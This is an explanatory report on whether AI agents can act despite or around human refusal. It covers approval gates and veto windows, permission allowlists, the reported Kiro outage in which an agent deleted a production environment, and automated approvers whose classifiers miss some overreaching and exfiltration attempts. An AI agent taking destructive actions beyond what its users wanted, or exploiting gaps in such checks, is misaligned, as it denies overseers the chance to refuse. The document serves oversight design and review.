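# Whether AI judgment or automation can bypass a human refusal, and how reviewers can detect it

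## What it means for a person to be able to refuse an automated action

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It can search a database or file a document, but also delete records, pay a bill or turn down an application for benefits. Organisations that deploy agents often promise that a person can refuse the more consequential actions before they happen. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, reports that most agents in production have points where a human operator can inspect a proposed action and approve, reject or correct it.

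A Reject button alone is little evidence that a person can refuse an automated action. The action may run before the person decides, without anyone asking them, or after they have said no. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs to know the order of the steps and what each step waits for, which is easier to explain with a concrete example and a few exact terms.

### A supplier payment

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for €48,000 arrives by email. The agent reads it, matches it to a purchase order and fills in a payment instruction. The company's payment system passes the instruction to the bank, which moves the money. A finance officer may refuse the payment at some point in this process. The decision chain is the whole sequence from the proposed payment to the money leaving the account, including the human steps.

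The protected effect is the consequence that the company wants a human decision to control, which here is money leaving its account. Other events in the payment process are easy to mistake for it, such as the agent marking the invoice as ready, a status changing from "draft" to "pending", or a button appearing on the officer's screen. An officer who can stop all of these events but not the transfer itself cannot refuse the payment.

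The point of no return is the moment after which the company can no longer undo the effect by its own action. Suppose this payment is an instant transfer, which the company cannot recall once the payment system releases it. The point of no return is then the moment of release. If the instruction instead sat in a queue until an evening bank run, the point of no return would come after release, because the company could still withdraw the queued instruction. Asking the supplier to return the money doesn't count as undoing the payment, because the supplier decides whether to return it.

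### Approval gate, veto window, notice afterwards

Engineers had terms for this long before AI agents existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of how much of a decision a computer takes over from a person. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a widely used version in 2000, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*. The scale runs from level 1, where the human does everything without the computer's help, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. Three levels in the middle determine whether a person can refuse.

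| Level | Wording of the 2000 version | The supplier payment | If the officer does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approved" | The payment system holds the payment until the officer approves it | The money stays |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The payment system announces the payment and releases it fifteen minutes later unless the officer cancels | The money goes |
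| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | The payment system releases the payment and then sends the officer a message | The money has already gone |

Level 5 is an approval gate: the chain waits, and cannot continue until a person approves. Level 6 is a veto window, a limited time in which a person can stop something that otherwise proceeds. At level 7 the officer gets notice after the fact. That can be useful for catching a pattern of bad payments, but it gives the officer no way to refuse this one. (At levels 8 and 9 even the notice becomes optional.)

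The levels describe how a system selects a decision or an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens treated this selection as one of four functions that a designer can automate, along with gathering information, analysing it and carrying out the action. So an agent may read and match all the invoices unaided and still be at level 5 for the payment. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether a person can refuse a process's result just from knowing that the process is "highly automated".

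*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws similar distinctions for today's agents, with looser names. It sorts actions into three tiers. Harmless actions, such as searches, run without approval. Irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as sending money, must wait for explicit approval. The middle tier is a "soft gate", where the agent acts, notifies the user and lets the user undo the result. This is level 7 on the 2000 scale with an undo option added, and the agent doesn't wait for approval. That is fine for modifying a file that the user can restore. But the guide also puts sending an email in this tier, which is odd, since a sent email is about as hard to take back as an instant money transfer.

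If a user doesn't answer an approval request, the same guide recommends notifying them again, proceeding with a safe default, or aborting. If someone configures the "safe default" for supplier payments as paying, the approval gate becomes a veto window. *Externalization in LLM Agents* has a similar ambiguity in its description of post-execution review, in which an agent acts and a person inspects the results before the agent commits them or continues. The finance officer can still refuse a payment if the inspection comes before the commit, but the money may already be gone if it only comes before the agent's next task.

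### What happens if nobody answers

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the person's causal role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, which is why it matters so much what happens when the person says nothing. The ten levels are arranged on a single scale of increasing machine authority, which makes this step look like any other.

Baum and Laux define the role of one human in a decision process. The human is "in the loop" if the process cannot effectively produce its output without that human's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. The human is "on the loop" if the process produces its output by default, but the human could intervene to prevent, modify or override it. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. A veto window gives the person this second role, because the action happens unless the person intervenes.

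A five-step scale from 1995 by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, summarised by Gawron, already separated systems that need the human's agreement from systems that the human can only veto. Baum and Laux add a way of classifying the awkward cases.

A gate and a switch look alike when an officer cancels a payment in time, because the officer's act was necessary for the outcome under either arrangement. So a record of one successful cancellation doesn't show which arrangement the company has. They differ when the officer is away, since the payment then waits if the company has a gate but goes through if it has a switch.

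An officer may also watch a payment and let it through. If the payment needs the officer's sign-off to take effect, the arrangement is a gate, even if signing has become routine. If it doesn't, watching has no causal effect on that payment. Baum and Laux still don't dismiss watching, because a vigilant officer would have stopped a defective payment, and much of good oversight consists of being ready to do so.

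Baum and Laux also distinguish people who can correct a single decision from people who can only correct the process. Suppose the company's auditor reads the payment logs every Friday, and its finance director sets the agent's spending limit in advance and may revise it based on what the auditor finds. Both influence what the agent does, but neither can stop the €48,000 payment on Tuesday afternoon. Baum and Laux's test is whether a person can intervene before the particular output takes effect, and the time involved matters only because it affects whether they can.

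The classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The payment chain can work the same way. If the officer must approve every new supplier, but payments to existing suppliers go out unless someone cancels them, a human is in the loop for adding suppliers but not for paying existing ones. The protected effect therefore has to be identified first, because a claim that a person can refuse means little unless it specifies what they can refuse.

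Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person at a switch may protect better than a perfunctory person at a gate, because somebody who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop without overseeing anything. That seems right about the quality of the person's judgment, though what the law requires of that person is a separate question. But a gate has an advantage that a switch can't match when it comes to whether a refusal can still arrive in time. The size of that advantage can be calculated, but the calculation first requires a definition of refusal.

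### Effective refusal

The phrase "effective refusal" appears in LUMINA-30, a self-published governance framework whose paper and overview are on Zenodo and GitHub. LUMINA-30's *IRREVERSIBILITY BOUNDARY KERNEL* defines an effective human refusal as one that can still "alter, delay, stop, or redirect a system before irreversible impact". LUMINA-30's *Formal Oversight and Effective Refusal* states that the elements of formal oversight, such as approvals, logs, dashboards and named supervisors, matter but do not by themselves show that a human refusal could have stopped anything.

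LUMINA-30 describes itself as non-binding, and it has no official standing. *Pre-Critical Recursive Cutoff*, the announcement of the framework's paper, calls a system "procedurally invalid" if human refusal is not effective before irreversible external impact. That is a stipulation, and a reader can reject it and still find the underlying distinction useful. The framework is also concerned with much larger events than a supplier's invoice, and its original term was "civilizational boundary". The same logic applies to a payment, because after a certain point refusing it has no effect.

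The LUMINA-30 framework breaks down the ability to refuse in more than one way. *When human oversight still exists*, a forum post presenting the framework, describes humans who can recognise, reject and interrupt a process. The *LUMINA 30 Boundary Check*, the framework's post-incident questionnaire, asks whether refusal was available, whether it was operationally effective and whether records can verify it. Neither version cleanly separates an officer who learned of the action too late from one who lacked the right to refuse, and those two failures need different fixes. This report therefore divides its working definition into four conditions, a division that LUMINA-30 does not make.

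1. Notice. The officer learned of this payment while the money was still in the account. Permission for the agent to use the payment system in general is not notice of €48,000 to a particular supplier. Products differ on this point: *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some coding agents ask about each literal command by default, while ChatGPT Actions, for one, asks about the tool that the agent wants to use.
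2. Authority. The officer's role allowed a refusal of this payment, and the payment system recognised that role.
3. Time. Between learning of the payment and the point of no return, the officer had long enough to look at it, decide and act.
4. Effect on the outcome. The officer's no would have kept the money in the account.

All four have to hold at the same time. Baum and Laux make the related point that the right causal position is not enough without the capacities, information and authority to use it.

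The fourth condition is about what would have happened, so an officer who approved every payment last year may have had an effective refusal throughout without ever using it. If an officer rejected a payment and it then failed because the bank's system was down, the officer may have had no effective refusal. The condition is stricter than LUMINA-30's wording, under which a refusal that only delays the system can count. If the officer's refusal delays the €48,000 payment by an hour and the payment system then sends it anyway, the refusal was not effective in the sense used here.

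The point of no return is easy to find for an instant transfer, but not for other protected effects. A benefits office can reverse a wrongful denial and pay the arrears, but that does not return a home the claimant lost in the meantime. For such cases, LUMINA-30 suggests asking beforehand what may become difficult or impossible to reverse if the action proceeds, and whether refusal must therefore be possible first. Answering takes judgment, and two careful reviewers might place the point of no return hours or weeks apart.

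### The refusal margin

Once the point of no return has a clock time, the condition on time becomes a subtraction:

refusal margin = time of the irreversible effect − time when a refusal would take hold

The second term is itself a sum:

time when a refusal would take hold = time the person reads the notice + time to judge + time to cancel

A positive margin means the refusal would have arrived with time to spare, and a negative margin means it would have arrived too late.

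Suppose the company uses a veto window. At 13:50:00 the payment system messages the officer, and at 14:05:00 it releases the payment because it has received no veto. The officer comes out of a meeting and reads the message at 14:06:00. Checking the invoice against the order takes four minutes and cancelling takes 30 seconds, so a refusal would take effect at 14:10:30. The margin is 14:05:00 minus 14:10:30, or minus 5 minutes 30 seconds.

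Even if the officer had decided instantly, the refusal would have taken effect at 14:06:30, a minute and a half too late. To refuse in time, the officer had to read the message by 14:00:30. Had the officer read it on arrival, the refusal would have taken effect at 13:54:30, with ten and a half minutes to spare. The length of a veto window is therefore of little use to reviewers unless they also know how long it takes someone to read the notice after it arrives.

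The point of no return matters as much. If the payment had joined a queue for a 17:00:00 bank run, and the company could have withdrawn it until then, the same officer reading the same message at 14:06:00 would have had a positive margin of 2 hours 49 minutes 30 seconds.

Nuclear safety analysts have long made this kind of calculation. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a "time margin" for what plant operators must do in a fire. The analyst takes the time from the start of the event until the action would no longer help, and compares it with the time needed for a cue to reach the operator and for the operator to diagnose the problem and carry out the response. These steps correspond closely to reading, judging and cancelling. Guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also calls for timed demonstrations in which staff perform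 the actions as far as possible, a step that is easy to skip in an office. The officer's four minutes should also come from a timed trial. The company has one advantage over the plant operators, because it set the 14:05:00 release itself, while their deadline depends on the fire.

An approval gate removes the race between the officer's decision and the payment. If a gate replaces the veto window, the payment system doesn't release the money at 14:05:00, because it has no approval. The officer reads the message at 14:06:00 and decides by 14:10:00 to reject the payment, so the money never leaves. The result would be the same if the officer took until the next morning. The margin formula doesn't apply, because there is no irreversible effect to time.

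This holds only if the gate waits for the officer's answer, never releases the payment on silence, and is the payment's only route to the bank. Such a gate makes the supplier wait whenever the officer is out. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which describes how to build software around agents, also warns that very frequent or time-pressured approval requests can make the reviewing worse. Some actions can't wait at all. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, where a person can set the thresholds beforehand but can't step in when the car has to brake. Most supplier invoices can wait an hour with little harm, so using a veto window for them gives up a protection that the company could easily have kept.

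### Never asked, asked too late, asked and ignored

When the money goes although the officer would have refused, or did refuse, there are three ways it can have happened.

The officer may never have been asked to approve the payment. The company might exempt payments below €50,000 from approval, or the officer might once have ticked a box that let the agent make payments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that human oversight needs two things that a consent screen at the start does not provide: a way to withdraw permission in the middle of a task, and an enforcement point, meaning a component that can stop the agent's request to another system.

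The officer may have been asked too late, as in the worked example. There, the margin was negative even though the message was accurate, the officer had the right to refuse, and the Cancel button may have worked at 14:04.

The system may also ask the officer and then ignore the answer. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a review as a sequence in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes according to the reviewer's input. A payment system could record a rejection and then release the payment anyway. The officer clicks Reject at 14:02:00, the screen confirms the rejection, and the money leaves at 14:05:00. This failure is the hardest of the three for the officer to notice, because everything on the screen looks correct.

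These three cases look the same on a bank statement, but each needs a different fix. A longer veto window doesn't help an officer who is never asked, and a faster alert doesn't help one whose rejection has no effect. None of the three requires a malfunction or a system that ignores its instructions. The €50,000 exemption, for example, is a setting that somebody chose, perhaps for good reasons.

A reviewer has to establish whose refusal the company promised to accept before deciding which failure occurred. Suppose the payment system asks a junior clerk, who says no, but the system accepts a refusal only from the finance officer. The system ignores the clerk's refusal and never asks the officer. Because the company promised that the officer could refuse, the relevant failure is not asking the officer.

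## How permissions let an action run without asking anyone

The company's authority configuration determines whether the finance officer hears about a payment in advance. This configuration consists of the roles, permissions, allowlists and exceptions that set which actions need whose approval. Suppose the payment system first identifies the account that made the request, then looks up that account's role, classifies the action, compares the amount with a limit and checks whether an exception applies. One ordinary setting at any of these steps can mean that nobody asks the officer.

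### From the login to the list of exceptions

Suppose the agent signs in with the finance manager's account because creating a separate one would have taken a week. The payment system then treats every request from the agent as the manager's own. If the manager can pay suppliers without a second signature, the agent can too. The company gave the manager this role because it trusted their judgment, but nobody decided to trust the agent to make payments alone.

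Coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, inherit roles in much the same way. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), makes a coding agent called Kiro. AWS's *Privacy and security*, a page of Kiro's documentation, warns that the agent works inside the developer's own environment and may access AWS credentials stored there. AWS recommends temporary credentials and, for sensitive work, removing credentials from the environment when the developer doesn't need them. (Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach altogether is a stronger version of the same fix.)

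If the agent has its own account and role, the type of action matters next. Many systems have an allowlist, a list of actions that run without approval, and one broad entry can allow more than many narrow ones. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives examples from git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files. An entry for `git log *` allows only the command that displays the history, while `git *` allows every git command, including ones that throw away unsaved work. Someone who writes the broader entry may only have wanted to stop being asked to approve harmless lookups. The equivalent for the company would be to allow every use of the payment tool so that the agent can check the status of old payments.

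People also create allowlist entries, often without thinking of them that way, by choosing an option when asked for approval. When a Claude Code user answers a request to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a permanent rule for all later sessions in that project. Kiro has a similar "Always allow" button and, according to AWS's *Permissions*, suggests a broader rule than the action the user has just approved. For example, a user who approves adding one folder to a project's history gets a suggested rule for adding anything, though they can narrow it. In Kiro's command-line version, according to AWS's *Managing tool permissions*, choosing "Trust" for a tool also approves any other requests for that tool waiting in the same batch.

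These permissions are standing approvals, where one answer covers actions the person has not looked at yet. Suppose that in March the officer approves a €300 invoice and ticks "don't ask again for this supplier". In November the same tick lets the €48,000 payment through. The officer's decision in March was not about this payment, and the approval had no amount limit or end date.

### A limit per payment or per total

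Companies often set a threshold so that small payments don't need anyone's approval. Suppose the officer must approve anything above €10,000, and a supplier delivers a €12,000 order in three parts, invoicing €4,000 for each. If the payment system compares each payment with the limit, all three go through without the officer's approval, but if it compares the running total, the third payment needs approval.

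| Payment | Amount | Limit applied per payment | Running total | Limit applied to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €4,000 | Runs | €4,000 | Runs |
| 2 | €4,000 | Runs | €8,000 | Runs |
| 3 | €4,000 | Runs | €12,000 | Waits for the officer |

Under the per-payment limit, all €12,000 leaves the account without anyone asking the officer. If the limit is L, n payments can move up to n × L this way, so the limit doesn't cap the total. Under the running total, at most €10,000 can leave before the officer is asked to decide.

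But even with the running total, the officer can refuse only the third payment, because the payment system has already paid out €8,000. To let the officer refuse the whole order, the system has to compare the order's full €12,000 with the limit before it releases the first €4,000.

The period a limit covers also matters. If the company pays a €48,000 invoice in twelve monthly instalments of €4,000, a limit of €10,000 a month stops none of them, while a limit of €10,000 a year stops the third. The company also has to choose whether to add up payments by supplier, by agent or for the whole company. Payments can stay under a limit even if nobody splits them to avoid the officer, since suppliers send invoices in parts for ordinary reasons.

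### Exemptions, and rules that disagree

The last step is the exception list, where the company might exempt administrators from approvals so that someone can still act when the approval process breaks down. This is reasonable for a person who uses the exemption twice a year, but if the agent runs under an administrator's account, the exemption covers everything it does. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode skips permission prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. An organisation can disable this mode in settings that its users cannot override. Kiro's enterprise policies go further in one respect, because administrators can use them to forbid an action or require the agent to ask first, but not to allow anything.

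A configuration with many authors will contain conflicting rules, so the order in which the software applies them also matters. Claude Code first checks rules that forbid an action, then rules that require asking for approval, then rules that allow the action, so a narrow permission can't override a broad prohibition. Kiro uses the same order, regardless of where each rule came from.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that connects a model to tools, lists ways permissions can go wrong, such as when an old "always allow" overrides a newer prohibition. The paper reports that its own harness does not meet the requirement to evaluate prohibitions before anything else. So if the finance director forbids payments to a supplier in October, a reviewer still has to check that the ban overrides an "always allow" set in March.

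### The Kiro outage of December 2025

An AWS outage in mid-December 2025 seems to have involved both an inherited role and a missing second approval. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, relying on AWS employees. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use. Engineers had allowed Kiro, the AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

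The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee was also referring to a second incident, which employees linked to another AWS tool, Amazon Q Developer.

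Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. According to Amazon, a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action by default.

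Amazon said the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

Both accounts describe a December interruption to AWS's cost-management features and an engineer with broad permissions. Amazon acknowledged that AI tools were involved but called this a coincidence. Its reply does not contradict the report that no second person had to approve the change.

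Amazon's explanation of user error conflicts with the claim that the AI caused the outage, but not with the claim that nobody else had to approve the deletion. Amazon's position is that the same outage could have followed if the engineer had typed the deletion by hand, using the same role. If that is right, the role let one person make the change alone, with or without Kiro, and the missing approval is part of Amazon's own explanation. The misconfiguration made the role broad enough that no colleague had a chance to refuse.

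"Bypassed approval" is accurate only in a weak sense. Under that role, the change didn't need a colleague's approval, so nobody who might have refused was asked. Neither account describes Kiro getting around a check. The two sides disagree about whether an engineer working alone with that role would have deleted the environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but a single outage can't show whether they are.

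The claim that Kiro prompts for permission by default doesn't help much, because users can change default settings and Amazon didn't specify in its reply how this engineer had configured Kiro. More importantly, the prompt goes to the person using Kiro, so even if the engineer saw it and clicked yes, there would still have been no second approver. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describes two-person approval as something Kiro itself normally requires. The Decoder describes it as something the engineers would normally need, which fits better with AWS's documentation.

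Later documentation also describes a narrower default than Amazon's wording suggests. AWS's *Autopilot* describes the default mode as one in which Kiro works through a task without asking at each step. AWS's security page, as updated in August 2026, specifies that in this mode Kiro applies most file changes immediately but asks before running commands that the user hasn't marked as trusted. These pages can't establish how Kiro behaved in December 2025. AWS now also advises users working with production resources to withdraw trust from Kiro's `aws` tool, so that Kiro asks before each use.

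After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. According to The Decoder, these measures fit poorly with the claim of user error. On the question of refusal, the two are consistent, because peer review limits what one person's mistake can do, though I'd put it differently if the question were blame.

What the colleague reviews matters more. A colleague who approves each change can refuse a deletion, but if they approve only the engineer's access to production, the engineer's agent could still delete something later without further approval. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

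Amazon gave a similar explanation in March 2026, after a further series of incidents. It said publicly that only one of them involved AI, that AI was not the cause, and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake do more damage than they should have (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss them.

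### Authority as what needs no new decision

Whether a colleague had to approve Kiro's changes affected its authority but not its capabilities. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to classify the AI systems it surveys, which help run online services. It ranks each system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision, regardless of the model's size, the fluency of its explanations or the number of cooperating agents. The paper applies this scale to 22 systems that use language models.

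| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Scores or ranks data that it receives | Interprets the result and acts | 0 |
| L1 | Retrieves, explains and recommends | Chooses and carries out every action | 14 |
| L2 | Chooses its own queries but changes nothing | Approves conclusions and all changes | 6 |
| L3 | Prepares or executes an action that a person explicitly approved | Authorises the action | 0 |
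| L4 | Executes reversible actions of a kind approved in advance | Sets the policy and reviews exceptions | 2 |

The word "new" matters in this definition because L3 requires approval for the particular action, while at L4 the person has already decided about a whole category. When the officer ticks "don't ask again", the agent moves from L3 towards L4 for that supplier, even though its model and instructions have not changed. If the organisation assessed the agent before the tick, it assessed an agent with less authority than the one it now runs.

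For L4, Zhao and colleagues also require limits on the permitted actions, trials on a small part of the service, checks on the result and a way to shut the system off. An agent with a broad inherited role may have the freedom of L4 without any of these safeguards. The Kiro outage looks like such a case, since deleting an environment and losing a service for 13 hours is hard to describe as a bounded, reversible action.

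The survey's counts are limited evidence about coding agents in companies, because it covers published systems for running services and mostly leaves coding agents out. It also records what each system did when researchers evaluated it, not what its design might permit, which matters more to a reviewer of refusals. For example, an agent whose role lets it pay without asking has that authority even if it has asked before every payment for a year.

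### How often users turn the questions off

Anthropic's figures suggest that users of coding agents often let them run commands without approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. That share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

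Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly the same actions. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. About 48% of active users had in effect allowed everything on the first reading, and about 24% on the second.

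In an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and more experienced users did so more often. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit a preference they already had.

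The two trends are compatible because a user can stop approving each action and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, that user has exchanged a gate for a switch. The interruption rate doesn't show how many interruptions came before the action took effect.

People seem to choose differently when asked in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites earlier research in which participants could set standing rules beforehand and mostly chose "ask". People may therefore grant broad permissions more because of repeated interruptions than because of a considered view about what an agent should be free to do, although the two groups of users may simply differ.

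Anthropic published its June figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated approver, so it had a reason to stress how readily people switch prompts off. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Future figures will therefore mean something different, because users on those plans no longer have to do anything to stop the prompts.

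### Comparing the policy with the permissions in force

A written policy is evidence of what the company intended. To find out whether the officer could have refused a particular payment, a reviewer has to reconstruct the permissions in force when the payment ran. Suppose the policy requires the officer's approval for payments above €10,000, and the reviewer starts work on 12 November with this history.

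| Time | Event | Person responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March, 09:12 | Standing approval for the supplier, with no limit on the amount | Finance officer |
| 20 June, 16:40 | Agent's role changes from invoice clerk to finance manager, to fix a login fault | IT administrator |
| 10 November, 14:05 | €48,000 payment runs without a question | None |
| 11 November, 08:30 | Standing approval removed and clerk's role restored | Finance director |

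A reviewer who looks only at the settings on 12 November would miss that they did not match the policy at 14:05 on 10 November. The history also shows that either earlier change was enough to let the payment through, assuming that a finance manager may pay any amount alone. If the director had removed only the standing approval, the agent could still have made the next large payment under the manager's role. The reviewer should therefore check separately for each exception whether the payment would still have run without it.

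It can be hard to reconstruct which permission rules were in force when an action ran. Claude Code has a command that lists every current permission rule and the file it comes from, but not past rules. Anthropic describes four settings files, plus settings that an organisation can deliver centrally, so a reviewer who reads only one file may miss the rule that allowed the action. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code keeps only the five most recent automatic backups of its configuration files, so the version in force on the day could be gone after a few busy weeks. Teams that keep their shared settings under version control have a better record, with an author and a date for each change.

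Some rules are never saved to a file. Kiro keeps a user's approvals for a session in memory until the session ends. Another program that starts a Kiro session can also request ready-made sets of permissions, and AWS warns that the active rules can include entries the user never wrote. The active rules can also change with the mode. Claude Code's auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules and restores them when the user switches to another mode. Because the saved files can't show which rules and mode were active, a reviewer needs a record of both from when the action ran.

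This reconstruction should exclude instructions to the agent. A prompt instruction such as "Always ask before paying" may influence what the agent attempts, but according to Anthropic's documentation, such instructions don't change what Claude Code allows.

The reviewer also needs to know who could have changed the settings, as well as who did. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes trying to change a permission with a person's credentials and then with the agent's, and confirming that only the first attempt succeeds. Kiro blocks the agent from writing to its own permission files for the same reason. If the agent could have edited the approval rules, the name beside a change may only identify the account the agent was using.

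An agent's permissions can match the policy and still give it more authority than its work requires. *Aletheia* (2026) tests for this in coding agents by removing a permission that a project's rules request and running the task again. It checks the resulting program rather than relying on the agent's report that it has finished. If the task still succeeds, the permission was unnecessary for that task. The company could try the same with its agent in a test copy of the payment system. If the agent can prepare a correct invoice for approval with the clerk's role, it does not need the manager's.

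## When the AI system decides whether to ask or whether to stop

Roles, limits and allowlists determine in advance which payments reach the finance officer. Some products now leave part of that decision to a model, case by case. A model can judge whether the €48,000 payment is serious enough to send to the officer, approve it in the officer's place, or interpret the officer's answer. If it wrongly treats the payment as routine or wrongly approves it, nobody asks the officer. If it misreads or disregards the officer's refusal, the payment may still go through.

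### Execute, ask or refuse

A fixed limit of €10,000 sends every larger payment to the officer and none of the smaller ones. A model could instead let the monthly rent through and send the officer a €900 invoice because the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to make this kind of choice.

Their model is a guard between an agent and the software it operates. Each time the agent proposes an action, it waits while the guard reads the user's task, the type of application, the steps so far, the proposed action and any stored note about the user's preferences. The guard then returns one of three decisions. "Execute" lets the action run without notifying anyone, "ask" puts a question to a person, and "refuse" blocks an action that the guard classes as unacceptable whatever the user intended.

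To choose, the guard works out a probability for each answer. If "refuse" is the likeliest, the action stops there. Otherwise the software compares the other two:

execute share = P(execute) ÷ (P(execute) + P(ask))

If the execute share reaches the operator's threshold, the action runs. Otherwise, the person gets a question. Suppose the guard gives the €48,000 payment a probability of 0.60 for execute, 0.30 for ask and 0.10 for refuse. The execute share is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.30), or about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.68, the officer gets a question, and with a threshold of 0.65, the payment runs without one. Chen and colleagues tried both thresholds and found comparable results overall, but the choice still determines whether this officer is asked. The threshold is part of the authority configuration, just as a spending limit is.

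To train and test the guard, the researchers ran nine real business applications on their own machines, including a ticketing system, a health records system and a password manager. An agent carried out tasks in them, and two language models labelled each step as execute, ask or refuse, following fourteen written patterns. The researchers settled the disagreements and checked the whole test set themselves. Together with tasks from five public benchmarks, this gave 9,203 labelled steps, 7,767 for training and 1,436 for testing.

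| Model | Correct answers | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked | Refused when it should have refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

The fourth column matters most to someone who wants to be able to refuse. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate of needless interruptions in the table, but it ran more than half of the actions it should have asked about. Safety Sentry ran 5.0% of them, or about 24 of some 490 steps. That figure excludes the steps Safety Sentry should have refused. It gave the wrong answer on 7.3% of those, and any that it executed also ran without anyone being asked.

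The comparison somewhat favors Safety Sentry because it had trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same fourteen patterns, while the other models had only a written prompt. Part of the other models' error is therefore disagreement with the researchers about when to ask. The researchers also chose the 0.68 threshold because it gave the fewest errors on the test set, though the check at 0.65 used separate data. The results on an email service that they had excluded from training are probably a better guide to a new deployment. Safety Sentry asked needlessly in 16.5% of cases there and failed to ask in 7.7%. When the researchers changed the model and software of the agent under review, the rate of failing to ask ranged from 5.5% to 14.7%.

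Reviewers should also check the stored notes about preferences, because a note that a user has already cleared some routine work can change the right answer from ask to execute. On pairs of cases where adding a note reversed the right answer, Safety Sentry was correct 87.0% of the time with the note present, and Claude Opus 4.7 only 56.5%. Such a note works like the officer's "don't ask again" tick, except that a model has to infer from a sentence which payments it covers.

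### Approving in a person's place

An automated approver goes further because it approves actions in the person's place. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it immediately runs read-only tools and actions covered by a user's narrow allow rules. It also immediately runs edits to files inside the project, since the user can review those later. It sends everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action before it runs.

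The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and requests the agent is trying to make. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. But this means that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

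A fast first check answers only yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a slower check, in which the classifier reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the slower check also let through more of the dangerous actions. Of 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, the first check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. On 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the organisation, the full process missed 5.7%.

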